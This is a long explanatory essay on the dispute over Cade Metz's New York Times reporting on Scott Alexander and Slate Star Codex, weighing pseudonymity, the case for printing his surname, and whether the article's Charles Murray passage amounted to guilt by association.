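# The debate over Cade Metz's reporting on Slate Star Codex: pseudonymity, fairness and trust in the press

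## What happened between Scott Alexander and The New York Times

In June 2020 a psychiatrist who blogged as Scott Alexander deleted his widely read site, Slate Star Codex, because Cade Metz, a reporter at The New York Times, planned to print his surname. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in February 2021. By then Alexander had left his job, started a new blog and published his full name, Scott Siskind. People have argued ever since about whether the newspaper had good reason to name him, whether the article smeared him, and what people should learn from the affair about journalists. Much of that debate depends on the order of events.

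### The blogger, his readers and the reporter

According to a biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, Alexander was born in 1984, studied philosophy and then medicine, and graduated from University College Cork in Ireland in 2012 before a residency in Michigan. "Scott" and "Alexander" are his real first and middle names. He wrote for the community blog LessWrong under the user name Yvain, then opened Slate Star Codex in February 2013. He had published 1,557 posts there by the time he took it down.

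The posts were long and covered a wide range of subjects, including psychiatry, drug trials, politics and philosophy. There were also short stories and many book reviews. One post from March 2020, "Face Masks: Much More Than You Wanted To Know", reviewed the medical literature and concluded that masks probably protected ordinary people from Covid-19 under some conditions, when American health authorities were advising otherwise. Metz first said he wanted to write about early warnings of this sort.

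The blog and LessWrong were the two main gathering places for the rationalist community, a network of writers and readers who study how to reason well and have long warned that advanced AI could be dangerous. The community's best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *A grand anticlimax* (2021) that established researchers such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the AI safety movement. Alexander considered himself an admirer of Yudkowsky and wrote about AI regularly. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes situations in which each person acts sensibly but the group ends up with an outcome nobody wanted, and it treats the risks of AI as another example. The blog also brought people into effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. When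 Rethink Charity surveyed the movement in 2017, Slate Star Codex ranked fourth among the ways respondents had first heard of effective altruism.

Technology workers read the blog for related reasons. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander says that he never worked in the industry and attributes his following there to his subjects, "scientific and technological progress, especially artificial intelligence". His 2020 reader survey drew about 8,000 replies and found that about 40% of readers worked in computing, a figure that the blogger Noah Smith cites in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021). Most readers therefore worked in other fields, though technology workers were heavily overrepresented. Aaronson, who became a friend of Alexander's, attributed the blog's appeal to the prose as much as the topics, and in June 2020 he praised its "humor and humanity and craftsmanship".

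Metz covers AI, robotics and driverless cars for the Times, and was previously a senior staff writer at Wired and the American editor of The Register, a British technology news site, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz*. He has continued to write about the rationalists since the Slate Star Codex story. On 4 August 2025 the Times published his article "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", about the rationalists and their Berkeley campus, Lighthaven. Eight days later he answered criticisms of the article in an interview, recorded in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025).

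### June 2020

In *Still Alive*, his January 2021 post, Alexander says the idea for the first article came from a reader of the blog, who told a Times reporter that it would make a good story. He wrote this to put an end to his own supporters' conspiracy theories. Metz spent part of June interviewing people in and around the community, including Aaronson, who had dealt with him before over quantum computing and trusted him. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, written the morning after the deletion, Aaronson describes "a huge panic" among rationalists when word of the article got around, since many of them expected a takedown. This suspicion came before the dispute over Alexander's name. Aaronson told Alexander and others that Metz meant well and that they should talk to him.

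In his deletion notice, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had told him to expect "a mostly positive piece" about an interesting gathering place for people in technology that had been ahead of the curve on some aspects of the coronavirus. Aaronson independently remembers Metz telling him in June that the rationalists' early accuracy about Covid had helped draw him to the subject. Both men later criticized the finished article, but Aaronson was still defending Metz in June, so there is little reason to doubt that this was the pitch. Alexander's accounts differ slightly on the dates. In his statement of February 2021, he placed the newspaper's interest in "early 2020", but in the deletion notice he wrote that he had spoken to the reporter only the week before. The notice is the better guide because he wrote it at the time.

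Metz had also found out Alexander's surname and said he would print it. Alexander asked him not to, for the sake of his patients and his safety. According to the notice, as relayed by Matthew Keys in *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow* (2020), Metz replied that using real names was Times policy and that he could not change it. Alexander had already published academic work under his surname, and a determined searcher could already connect it to the blog.

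Late on Monday 22 June, Alexander deleted everything on the blog and left the notice in its place. He had told the Times that he would do so unless it promised to leave his name out. He gave it very little time to answer because he feared that, with more than a day's warning, it could publish first. He later apologised for this, saying that it must have looked like a bizarre ultimatum. The notice did not name Metz, but Aaronson named him in a post the next morning, reasoning that the name was already easy to find on the blog's Reddit forum.

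It is unclear how close the Times was to publishing anything. A source told the technology site The Verge that "not a word" of the story existed when the blog came down. The Times would not discuss unpublished work, and said only that when reporting on newsworthy or influential people, it aims to give readers all the accurate and relevant facts.

By Alexander's count, 513,000 people read the notice, far more than usually read the blog. He asked them to write politely to the newspaper's technology editor, and somewhere between hundreds and thousands did, filling her personal work inbox, for which he also apologised. He heard that enough readers cancelled their subscriptions for customer service staff to start asking callers whether it was "about that blog thing". Several technology figures began a campaign to refuse interviews with the Times. *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times*,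 published in The Daily Beast that week, reported that the newspaper's staff disagreed over the decision.

A petition, whose organisers included several people from the rationalist community, asked only that the Times respect Alexander's request to keep his real name out of the planned piece. More than 6,000 people signed in the first few days. Alexander gave the total as 7,500 in January 2021, and Aaronson, who had signed, gave it as 8,000 that February. The figures differ mainly because people recorded them on different dates and rounded them. The signatories included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt, the philosopher Peter Singer and the investor Paul Graham, whose support made it harder to dismiss the protest as coming only from fans.

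### From the deletion to the new blog

In July Alexander put the old posts back online with the comments switched off. In an update that September, he wrote that he had not heard from the Times whether the article would run. He would have assumed it had been dropped, except that someone had approached an acquaintance of his for another interview in August. Strangers had begun posting his surname on Twitter to harass him. He called anonymity "a losing battle", and he and his employer had agreed that he would gradually leave. He was also negotiating with Substack, which hosts paid newsletters.

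Alexander returned on 21 January 2021 with a Substack blog called Astral Codex Ten. He ended the opening post, *Still Alive*, by giving his name as Scott Siskind. He also wrote that he had left his clinic, partly because he doubted he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure and partly because people were already phoning to try to get him fired. He had founded his own small practice, Lorien Psychiatry, to treat uninsured patients cheaply. He wrote that the Times had done the right thing in deciding not to publish, and that he had "no remaining beef with them".

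He was wrong about the decision. The article came out on 13 February, a little over three weeks later.

Alexander had already signed a post with the name "Siskind" when the Times printed it. The quarrel is about the intention the newspaper declared in June 2020 and what it led him to do. Yet both sides often speak of the Times "doxxing" him (publishing identifying facts about him against his will), or not doxxing him, as if the article had settled the matter. Neither side disputes that the newspaper declared the intention. Metz discussed it on 16 March 2024 with Zack M. Davis, a rationalist blogger who signs himself ZMD and who published an edited transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024). Metz said that he and his colleagues had "countless discussions" about the name. He said he had wanted a conversation with Alexander, and it "quickly spiraled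 out of control".

The newspaper's share of the blame for the damage is harder to judge. Alexander suspected that he had set off a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to keep something quiet draws attention to it. Strangers spread his name across Twitter after he had told half a million people that he wanted it kept private. He would not have told them if Metz had agreed to leave the name out. But he chose to respond by deleting the blog, and *Still Alive* concedes that this was not the most rational choice. He defended it there as the kind of self-sacrificing gesture that makes a powerful opponent more cautious next time.

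### The article of February 2021

"Silicon Valley's Safe Space" was no longer a story about Covid. It presented the blog as "the epicenter" of the rationalists and "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche", a line that Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* quotes in order to attack it. Its argument was roughly that people who run technology companies make decisions that eventually affect millions of others, so it matters what they read and what ideas they are willing to entertain, and a number of them read Slate Star Codex. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it essential reading among "the people inventing the future"; Graham had endorsed it; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe read it; and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter. The article said that the blog's commitment to free speech let nearly anyone into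 the discussion, and that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists". Metz then went through posts in which Alexander had touched on race, feminism and affirmative action, and connected him with contentious figures, above all Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. Turning to AI, the article said that the founders of the laboratory DeepMind shared the rationalists' fear that AI might turn against humanity, and therefore felt that few others were fit to build it. It described Silicon Valley as a community of iconoclasts "struggling to decide what's off limits for all of us".

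Even readers with no stake in the blog disagreed about the article's point. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) took the thesis to be that technology magnates are in league with the far right, considered this a serious subject, and complained that Metz had buried it under a tenuous story about one blog. Aaronson decided, after a night's thought, that the article was really about rationalism as a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. A journalist who covers Silicon Valley, writing in Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, agreed with two of the article's critics but didn't think they contradicted it as much as they supposed. Alexander responded within a day, disputing four of the article's claims and calling it retaliation for his protest.

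### Seven questions in one quarrel

Essays for and against piled up through that February, and many of them talked past one another. Tanner Greer, who writes the blog The Scholar's Stage, noticed why. In The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* he observed that the participants "are not actually debating the same thing", and he counted at least seven separate questions:

1. Was it acceptable to reveal Alexander's identity?
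2. Did the article misrepresent the blog, the rationalists or their ties to Silicon Valley?
3. If it did, was the cause malice or something more ordinary?
4. May journalists upend the lives of the people they cover, and may those people make the journalists pay for it?
5. Is the trouble peculiar to the Times, or does it run through American journalism?
6. Do technology leaders expect reporters to act as publicists, or are reporters biased against technology?
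7. Does the affair show that new "West Coast" institutions should replace the old "East Coast" ones?

Greer had helped to organise the petition, and he answered the first two questions firmly against the newspaper. But he thought the talk of a "hit job" silly and conspiratorial, which put him at odds with many of his fellow signatories. He argued that an answer to one question does not settle the others. Someone can think Alexander expected more privacy than a famous writer can have and still believe that reporters are unfair to technology companies. He added that some participants had an interest in conflating the questions, since a reader angry about the name is easier to turn against newspapers in general.

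Most of the argument since has been about three questions: whether the Times should have been willing to print Alexander's full name at all, whether the article it eventually ran was fair to its subject, and what anyone is entitled to conclude about the press from the case of one blogger and one reporter. The third question covers most of the rest of Greer's list.

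## Whether the newspaper should have printed his name

When ZMD interviewed Metz in 2024, he asked what public interest there had been in revealing Alexander's surname. Metz's answer rests on four premises:

1. Alexander was influential, and so he was worth writing about.
2. A newspaper leaves out facts about such a person only for "a really good reason", for instance because he is in a war zone or otherwise in real danger.
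3. The surname was obvious. Metz needed less than five minutes to find it.
4. Alexander's worry that exposure would breach the ethics of psychiatry was "his issue, not mine".

Metz concluded that the Times "ceases to serve its purpose if we're leaving out stuff that's obvious".

He did not explain what readers would have gained from the surname, and in his view he didn't have to. He treats publication as the default, so anyone who wants a fact left out must justify the omission. Much of the quarrel is about who must give a reason, and Alexander started from the opposite default. In *Still Alive*, he wrote that he begins with a right to anonymity, and that the newspaper needed "an affirmative case" for taking it away.

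### Influence

Metz was right that the blog had influence. Technology executives praised it, and David Gerard writes in *CoinDesk's new scammer identity protection rule* that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's most powerful adviser, was a huge fan. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, tells readers that he and Alexander know each other and have a low opinion of each other.

Metz's own evidence is weaker. He told ZMD that Alexander's influence became "super clear" after Alexander deleted the blog. But people were protesting against the plan to name him, and their protest can't have justified that plan. Metz also mentioned that OpenAI's 2024 reply to a lawsuit by Elon Musk refers to Slate Star Codex, but that reply came almost four years after the decision.

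A blog can be newsworthy even if its author's surname isn't. Alexander had no objection to reporters describing him as a psychiatrist in his thirties who lived in Oakland, since his "About" page had said so for years. Those facts help readers judge what he knows about medicine. His surname would mainly let them look up other things about him. One commenter on LessWrong could see no public benefit in that unless "Scott Alexander" turned out to be Mark Zuckerberg or someone else with an important public record under another name. Another replied that if Alexander had been involved in shady business dealings, readers who knew his name could have found out even if the reporter had missed it. Metz already knew the surname and could have searched for such things, but he mentioned none when ZMD asked him about the public interest.

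Alexander also denied that writers should lose any protection by becoming influential. Most influential people started with a few readers and then got a few more. He asked whether Paul Graham, his best-known reader, was "some weird kind of basilisk" whose stare turned people into fair game. Journalists wrote to tell him that their profession has a long tradition of guessing at hidden identities, such as that of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. He answered that he wasn't sure the public needed to know Nakamoto's name either. Few people would go that far. Louise Perry (2021), in *The Slate Star Codex saga proves a new blasphemy code is emerging*, made the more modest point that Alexander "has never invited fame", and she refused to print his surname even after he had published it himself. Metz thinks Alexander "chose to be a super-popular blogger". He did choose to publish,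 but a writer can want readers for his essays without wanting attention to other parts of his life.

### The rule at the Times

Metz had at first cited a policy of using real names, but the newspaper mentioned no such rule in its public statements. Eileen Murphy, its head of communications, wouldn't tell Keys whether Metz had consulted an editor about it. Keys found a 2017 article by Philip Corbett, the Times's standards editor, on when to withhold names. Corbett discussed victims of sexual assault, children, people worried about their safety and people who might be naive about publicity. He wrote that "no set of guidelines can cover every situation" and that editors try to balance fairness and privacy against telling readers what they know, which leaves an editor free to print a name or withhold it.

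The Times has strict written rules about anonymous sources, which it tightened in 2016. In *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, Jasper Jackson (2020) thought the rules were good on the whole, because anonymity lets paid spokespeople spin and lets accusers avoid backing up what they say. But editors wrote them mainly for people commenting on something other than themselves, and Alexander was the subject of the story. Jackson suspected that the newspaper might be applying its procedures without much thought. He also allowed that the name might be essential to the story, which nobody outside the Times had read, and he advised people to wait for it. The published article was about what powerful people in technology read and which ideas they tolerate, and it could have made that argument just as well using the name "Scott Alexander".

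Critics quickly accused the Times of inconsistency. Reason complained that the paper had recently honoured similar requests. Tobias Hoonhout (2020) argued in *What an NYT reporter's doxing threat says about the paper's 'standards' online* that, without a hard-and-fast rule, it was hard to believe the reporter had no way to secure anonymity. The critics' favourite example was a left-wing podcaster for whom the Times had been willing to use the pen name "Virgil Texas". Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander offering to explain the newspaper's standards, and each gave a different explanation. He guessed that the Times had some kind of rule, with exceptions for a few sympathetic groups such as sex workers, and that he had landed in a department that followed it closely.

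Metz's later account also suggests that no rule forced the Times to print the name. He told ZMD that he and his colleagues had discussed the matter many times and then "decided". So the Times probably could have left the name out. That doesn't make printing it wrong, since an editor might think the newspaper had been too generous to Virgil Texas.

Alexander had some evidence that he was in enough danger to qualify for an exception. CoinDesk's *I Failed Terribly at Keeping My Identity Secret* (2020) quotes his deletion notice, which said that he had received death threats and that someone on an anti-psychiatry forum had offered a bounty for damaging information. A CoinDesk editorial supporting him noted that a regular commenter on his blog had been the victim of "swatting", a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home. By Alexander's account, Times staff who debated the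 matter privately weren't convinced because, they argued, everyone gets death threats online and he had given no proof that his were credible. He later more or less agreed, writing that the threats came from "losers" and that anonymity had made him feel safe and comfortable but wasn't "literally necessary to keep me alive". He therefore didn't meet Metz's standard, but he objected to having to prove he was a victim at all.

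### Five minutes

Jackson took about half an hour to find Alexander's real surname, which he left out of his article, and thought many people would need only five minutes. Alexander estimated that someone with a little internet savvy could find it in a minute or two.

All of these figures are for someone who knows the blog and wants the surname. A patient already knows his doctor's surname and types it into a search engine. Alexander said that most people who did this did not find the blog. He had left some older pages under his real name online so that casual searchers would land on them instead. An article in the Times containing both names would have put the blog near the top of the results for any patient, colleague or employer who looked him up. Metz's five minutes therefore don't show how well the blog was hidden from the people Alexander was hiding it from.

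Gerard thinks there was nothing left to hide. Alexander had used his surname freely in public for years and had published material from the blog under it in an academic book, so Gerard calls the charge of doxxing "simply false". But he grants that an obscure academic book is very different from The New York Times. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy* points out that naming Alexander would have broken no law, and that "doxxing" has no clear definition beyond the publication of things like bank account numbers. Calling it doxxing therefore doesn't settle much. Alexander compared himself with people whose naked pictures have leaked online, who may still reasonably object if the Times prints them. The comparison is lurid, but it shows that a newspaper can do new harm by printing something that was already easy to find.

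Metz makes the decent reply that readers lose confidence in a newspaper that withholds what they can look up themselves. A commenter under ZMD's transcript agreed, saying he would think much less of a reporter who wrote about a mysterious figure whom he, the commenter, could identify in two searches. That criticism would be fair if an article made a mystery of its subject, but a reporter can avoid it by saying in one sentence that "Scott Alexander" is a pen name and that its owner asked the newspaper not to print his surname.

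### Psychiatrists and their patients

As a psychiatrist, Alexander argued that patients do worse when they know their psychiatrist too well. Many therapists try to be what he calls "blank slates". A patient may treat the therapist like a distant father or an abusive boyfriend, and the two can then examine those feelings. This gets harder when the patient knows the therapist's actual opinions and home life. One of Alexander's teachers kept a photograph of his children in his office until a patient asked about it, then took it home that night and never displayed anything personal there again. Alexander considered the man an extreme case, but he wrote that all psychiatrists think about the problem and that better psychiatrist-bloggers than he had stopped writing because of it. In his 2021 statement, he added that his mentors had given him the same advice.

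Alexander also had a more practical reason for using a pseudonym. Early in his career he blogged under his real name, and an interviewer for the job he most wanted found the blog and questioned whether having one was professional. He did not get a training post that year. He then deleted the blog and started a new one without his surname.

Metz called this Alexander's issue, and in one sense it was. The Times had not promised anyone that patients would know nothing personal about their psychiatrist, and Alexander took a risk by writing for a huge audience while seeing patients. Even Aaronson had doubted that he could keep the blog and the profession apart forever. But some of the harm would have fallen on patients, who had taken no such risk. A reporter weighing whether a fact will hurt people has to consider them too, even though protecting them is somebody else's duty.

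Patients might also want to know. One commenter under the transcript described therapy as a "credence good", a service whose quality the customer can't easily judge even after buying it, which gives the customer reason to want more information about the seller. The commenter imagined a psychiatrist who spends half the week seeing patients and the other half as a white-supremacist politician under another name. Most people would want to be told. Will Wilkinson made a milder version of this argument against Alexander in "Grey Lady Steel Man", a defence of Metz that Newcomer recommended. Wilkinson suspected that Alexander worried less about no longer being a blank slate to his patients than about how female or black patients would react to particular posts. If so, those patients might have found the information useful. But that is a guess about motive, and Alexander's trouble with employers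 began with a blog that he says had nothing controversial on it. Metz was also writing about the blog, not trying to inform Alexander's patients.

### A better case for real names

Metz's defenders have arguments that he didn't use. Gerard argues that if people who run technology companies and governments take ideas from a writer, the public may fairly ask who he is, and may want to connect his name with whatever else he has done. His clearest example comes from his own field, cryptocurrency. In response to the affair, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk adopted a policy of respecting pseudonyms unless there was "overwhelming public interest" in exposing them, and promised that the policy wouldn't protect proven scammers. Gerard replied that scammers are mostly repeat offenders, so by the time anyone has proved anything the victims' money is gone. He is surely right about people who ask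 the public for money, but Alexander asked readers mainly for their time, and Gerard himself thought there were strong arguments on both sides in Alexander's case.

Wilkinson defends a broader norm of writing under one's own name. He argues that people who do so have to consider how others will take what they say, and that a liberal society needs this pressure to keep bigotry in check. He would make exceptions for people in abusive relationships, vulnerable minorities and those living under tyrannies. He also objects that a real right to anonymity would require silencing everyone who knows the writer's name. That would count against a law, but Alexander was asking for a custom, which he said most of the early internet had observed. Wilkinson's main argument is harder to dismiss, but it works least well for someone like Alexander, who had written under one pseudonym for seven years and had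 a reputation to lose under it.

Elizabeth Spiers, who co-founded the gossip site Gawker and later edited The New York Observer, argues in *My New Band Is* that reporters rarely bear their subjects any malice and that subjects don't get to control how a story portrays them. She advises people who dread an article to ask themselves what they are afraid of and why they'd rather the public didn't know. Her argument is a good answer to those who saw a plot against Alexander, and it explains why no newspaper would give him a veto. But she doesn't discuss his surname directly, and her argument doesn't supply a reason for printing it. An editor could have left it out without giving him a say over anything else.

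A post on the EA Forum in June 2020 was angrier. It put "dox" in quotation marks and expressed dismay that effective altruists had rallied round a blogger whom it accused of supporting eugenics and white supremacy. Commenters disputed those charges by quoting the passages at greater length. The post never quite argues that the Times should print the surname. Its best point is that some of the protesters had threatened to publish the home addresses of Metz and his editor. Gerard made a similar point, saying that as far as he knew, Metz was the only person whose private details anyone had exposed in the affair that summer. This doesn't strengthen the case for naming Alexander, but it did weaken his supporters' standing to complain.

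### Other people's names

Metz stated a general principle, so it should give sensible results for other people, such as actors with stage names. A commenter under the interview pointed out that a newspaper can write about Charlie Sheen's influence on film without mentioning that his legal name is Carlos Estévez. An article about his childhood and his parents would probably include it. In both cases the editor's decision depends on whether the name bears on the story, and it hardly matters that anyone can look it up.

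Richard Horton, an English police officer, is a harder case for Metz's principle. His anonymous blog NightJack won the Orwell Prize, and in 2009 The Times of London, which is unrelated to The New York Times, exposed him after hacking his email. He had to delete the blog to keep his job. Horton was influential and not in a war zone, so on Metz's principle a reporter who had learned his name honestly should have printed it, and the public would have lost a rare account of police work. Jackson considers Alexander's claim weaker than Horton's, since Alexander was not a whistleblower and could have written most of his posts without being a psychiatrist. That seems right, but Metz's principle makes no distinction between the two men.

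In December 2023 Forbes identified "Beff Jezos", the leading voice of a movement for building AI as fast as possible, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Forbes gave his growing influence as its reason, much as Metz had with Alexander. The case for naming Verdon was stronger, because readers learned that he was running a start-up that made AI hardware and stood to gain from what he advocated as Jezos. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still condemned Forbes and defended Verdon's right to build a reputation under a pseudonym, even though he thinks views like Verdon's could get everyone killed.

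The Times took the opposite course in July 2025. For an article about the college application of Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, it used data supplied by a blogger called Crémieux, who often writes about race and IQ. It agreed not to name him, but told readers that his identity was public elsewhere. Crémieux was a source, though, and sources often give information only if they are promised anonymity. Even so, the newspaper left out a name that readers could easily find, and evidently didn't think this kept it from serving its purpose.

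### How much harm it did

When he deleted the blog, Alexander acknowledged that his fears might be "totally overblown". Some LessWrong commenters now think they were. One wrote in 2024 that none of the consequences he feared had happened, that he probably hadn't needed to leave his job, and that he was much better off financially on Substack. Alexander had joked in 2021 that he had "moved to Substack and made a lot of money", as everybody with a grudge against the media does.

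Others replied that Alexander had already been harmed before the article appeared. By then he had given up his job and spent months rearranging his life and his security. He also lost a five-figure sum in advertising and donations while the blog was down. His new practice would not take readers of the blog as patients, which suggests he was sincere about wanting to be a blank slate to his patients. Nobody can know what would have happened if the Times had printed his surname while he was still at the clinic, because he left first. His success since then doesn't settle the question either. One commenter compared him to someone who leaves a miserable job and finds a wonderful one, for which the old employer deserves no credit.

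The commenter who gave the most careful defence of the newspaper in that discussion argued that influential people usually have other options, so a newspaper that names only influential people will seldom ruin anyone. Alexander's recovery fits that pattern. The commenter still thought, on balance, that protecting pseudonyms did more good than exposing them. The main objection was that the policy also affects people who never appear in a newspaper. A blogger who sees what happened to Alexander, and doubts that he would recover as well, may decide to write less or to stop. Alexander heard from people who had already deleted their blogs out of fear, and from others who wished they had. Graduate students wrote to him about the risk to academic jobs, and a far-left blogger had a story similar to his own. People who write to a blogger during a privacy scandal are not a random sample, so the letters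 don't show how common the fear is, only that it existed before Metz's reporting and that much of it was fear of employers.

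## Whether the article was guilt by association

Guilt by association means discrediting someone by linking him to a disreputable person, without showing that he shares the view that makes that person disreputable. The charge against Metz rests mainly on two sentences about Charles Murray. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", whom he described as having proposed a link between race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. He added that in another post Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

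Metz never states what Alexander thinks about race and intelligence, but most readers will think they know. Philosophers call this implicature. Readers assume that a writer includes a fact because it is relevant, and they supply whatever connection would make it relevant. Metz describes Murray here only by his view of race and IQ, so readers will suppose that Alexander aligned himself with that view. The article's next sentence, also about Murray's view, seems to confirm this.

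To judge the passage, it helps to ask whether each of its sentences is true, whether the conclusion they suggest follows from them, whether that conclusion is true anyway, and whether its truth would excuse weak evidence.

### What the post said

Metz's first sentence refers to the post "Three Great Articles On Poverty, and Why I Disagree With All Of Them". In it, Alexander placed himself and Murray in the same corner of a grid of opinions about poverty. In the paragraph that mentions Murray, which Alexander reprinted in his rebuttal, he wrote that both men doubted whether a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code. He didn't think Murray was very hopeful about the trucker's children either. He said that neither man would "dare reduce all class differences to heredity" and that both favoured a guaranteed basic income. The blog Assistant Village Idiot (2016) had copied out the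 passage word for word that May, so Alexander did not soften it after the Times took an interest in him.

Both of Metz's sentences are true. Alexander did align himself with Murray on job retraining and a basic income, and he admits that he once noted Murray's offensive views on race. But it doesn't follow that Alexander shares those views. People can agree about a basic income and disagree about almost everything else, and reporting a belief doesn't show that the reporter shares it. Metz reports Murray's beliefs in one of those two sentences, and nobody concludes that he shares them.

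Alexander and his defenders make the post sound a little milder than it is. Alexander calls the point of agreement "unrelated", and Robby Soave writes in Reason that Alexander was "merely" agreeing about a basic income. But someone who won't reduce *all* class differences to heredity presumably allows that some are hereditary. Aaronson describes the post more accurately as "hereditarian leftism", roughly the view that people inherit much of their ability and that society should look after those who inherit less. A LessWrong commenter who disliked the article thought many readers would take the paragraph to refer to race, even though Alexander doesn't mention it. The commenter wondered why Metz hadn't simply quoted it, since an honest quotation would have made many Times readers think less of Alexander.

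Spiers defends the newspaper by saying that the article was fairly short and that brevity can lead to oversimplification. That explains a good deal of the oversimplification in the article, but not the sentence about Murray. Metz could have added three words to say that Alexander aligned himself with Murray "on basic income", but there would then have been little reason to mention *The Bell Curve*.

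### Metz's answer and Alexander's

In the 2024 interview, ZMD called the passage "a pretty sleazy guilt-by-association attempt". Metz readily agreed that one can quote a writer on one subject without sharing his other views. But he said that what he wrote was true, and that people could interpret it differently. He added that a great deal of reporting lay behind the story, much of which never appeared in it, and that Alexander and his community often discussed these subjects, with a lot of "dancing around" them. He also found it ironic that people who think such subjects should always be open to discussion objected when he raised them.

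ZMD admitted the irony, but he may have conceded too much. Metz's critics would have had less to complain about if Metz had written what he thought Alexander believed and how he knew, instead of hinting at it. The unpublished reporting may explain why Metz felt confident, but his readers never saw it, so it gave them no reason to share his confidence.

In his rebuttal, Alexander called the passage "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood", but further down he wrote that he didn't want to accuse the newspaper of lying, "exactly". He compared the article to a joke summary of *The Wizard of Oz* in which a girl kills the first person she meets, then joins three strangers to kill again. The joke describes the passage better than "falsehood" does. Aaronson thought the whole article worked this way, through word choice and omission, and that Metz could have made anything sound shady by the same methods.

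Metz also mentioned that Alexander's list of recommended blogs had once included Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writing on race appeals to white nationalists. Aaronson and Soave reply that Land was then known mainly for writing about AI and philosophy. Metz also wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as something close to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander answers that he meant a particular group whom he accused, in 2014, of bullying people until they were suicidal. He adds that by 2017 he had crossed the line out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. This complaint is weaker than the one about Murray, because Metz did write "some feminists" and a reporter can still quote a sentence that its author has crossed out.

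Aaronson says that the article contained no false statements, but Soave found one that looks false. James Damore, a Google engineer, lost his job over a memo about why the company employed so few women in technical roles. Metz wrote that Damore had attributed this to biological differences, "not anything else", and that a reader of the blog had noticed similarities to Alexander's writing. Damore actually wrote that such differences "may in part explain" the gap. Metz made the memo sound more extreme than it was, and then connected it to Alexander.

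### If the conclusion was true

Some commenters under ZMD's transcript thought Alexander's defenders were avoiding the obvious. The most persistent one granted that Metz was "cheating with the citations" but called it a minor sin because, in their view, Alexander really does agree with Murray about race and IQ. This commenter supposed that Metz had interviewed many people who knew Alexander, decided whom to trust, and couldn't fit the evidence into a newspaper article. The commenter argued that a reader who believed the article's hint about Alexander's views simply because it was in the Times would have ended up with a true belief. The commenter compared Alexander's supporters to a man who is cheating on his girlfriend and is outraged that she suspects him on such flimsy evidence.

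Much of this debate rests on a private email that Alexander wrote in 2014, which became public in February 2021. In it he gave his opinion of "HBD", or human biodiversity, adherents' label for the idea that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. He asked the recipient to "NEVER TELL ANYONE I SAID THIS". The exchange also dealt with the neoreactionaries, writers who reject democracy and equality. By Will Wilkinson's account, Alexander admitted to finding a lot of value in their thinking and said he was hard on them in public partly to keep people from suspecting this. Commenters on both sides treat the email as genuine. One reads it as an outright admission of hereditarian views. Another objects that Alexander never defined HBD and seems to have been privately deferring to what he took to be expert opinion.

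Some readers called Alexander's rebuttal cowardly because he had shown what the quoted post was about without saying what he thought of *The Bell Curve*. He answered them under his own name later that February in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: The Cult of Smart*, about a book on education by the socialist writer Freddie deBoer. He said that he had never read *The Bell Curve*. On the cause of the gap in test scores between races, he wrote that he would usually defer to experts, but the surveys he could find seemed to show most of them attributing it to a mixture of genes and environment. He asked readers to tell him if those surveys were wrong. His own estimate was "I am still freaking out about this, go away go away go away". He wrote that he was far surer that all human beings are morally equal and deserve respect whatever their academic achievement, and that deBoer should have told readers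 that the cause of the gap has no bearing on the need for racial equality. Alexander no longer avoids the subject in public, and in January 2025 he published a post on estimates of national IQ.

Alexander's own words support a weak reading of Metz's suggestion better than a strong one. They show that he takes a genetic explanation seriously and has been unable to dismiss it, but not that he took his views from Murray or shares Murray's confidence. A reader who learned only that he had "aligned himself" with Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, would be unlikely to guess that Alexander had expressed worry and qualified his views.

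Another commenter offered a more interesting defence, that Alexander made his sympathies known through many small, deniable hints, so it's unfair to complain that any one of Metz's examples is thin. Someone else pointed to Alexander's essay "Kolmogorov Complicity", named after a Soviet mathematician who said what the regime wanted about politics and used his standing to protect honest science. Alexander wrote there that people in such a position "might occasionally let themselves be seen associating with slightly heretical positions", so that others with doubts would know whom to approach. Metz had remarked in the article that Alexander's roundabout style left many people wondering what he really believed. The commenter therefore took the Murray sentences as an example of the strategy, with Alexander bringing up Murray on a subject where it was safe to agree with him. Metz may have had something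 like this in mind when he spoke of dancing around. But readers could see the strategy only if they knew the subject was safe, and Metz left that out.

Other commenters replied that a true conclusion doesn't make a bad argument good. One wrote that you don't need to count a cat's bones to reject an argument that it has 212 of them because the moon is round. ZMD wrote that a prosecutor shouldn't get away with a tenuous case just because the defendant is guilty. Another commenter added that Alexander could have answered a plain accusation but had no good way to answer a hint. The commenter compared this to a woman who complains to friends that her boyfriend liked a known cheat's photograph on Instagram, but doesn't mention that it was a photograph of a sunset.

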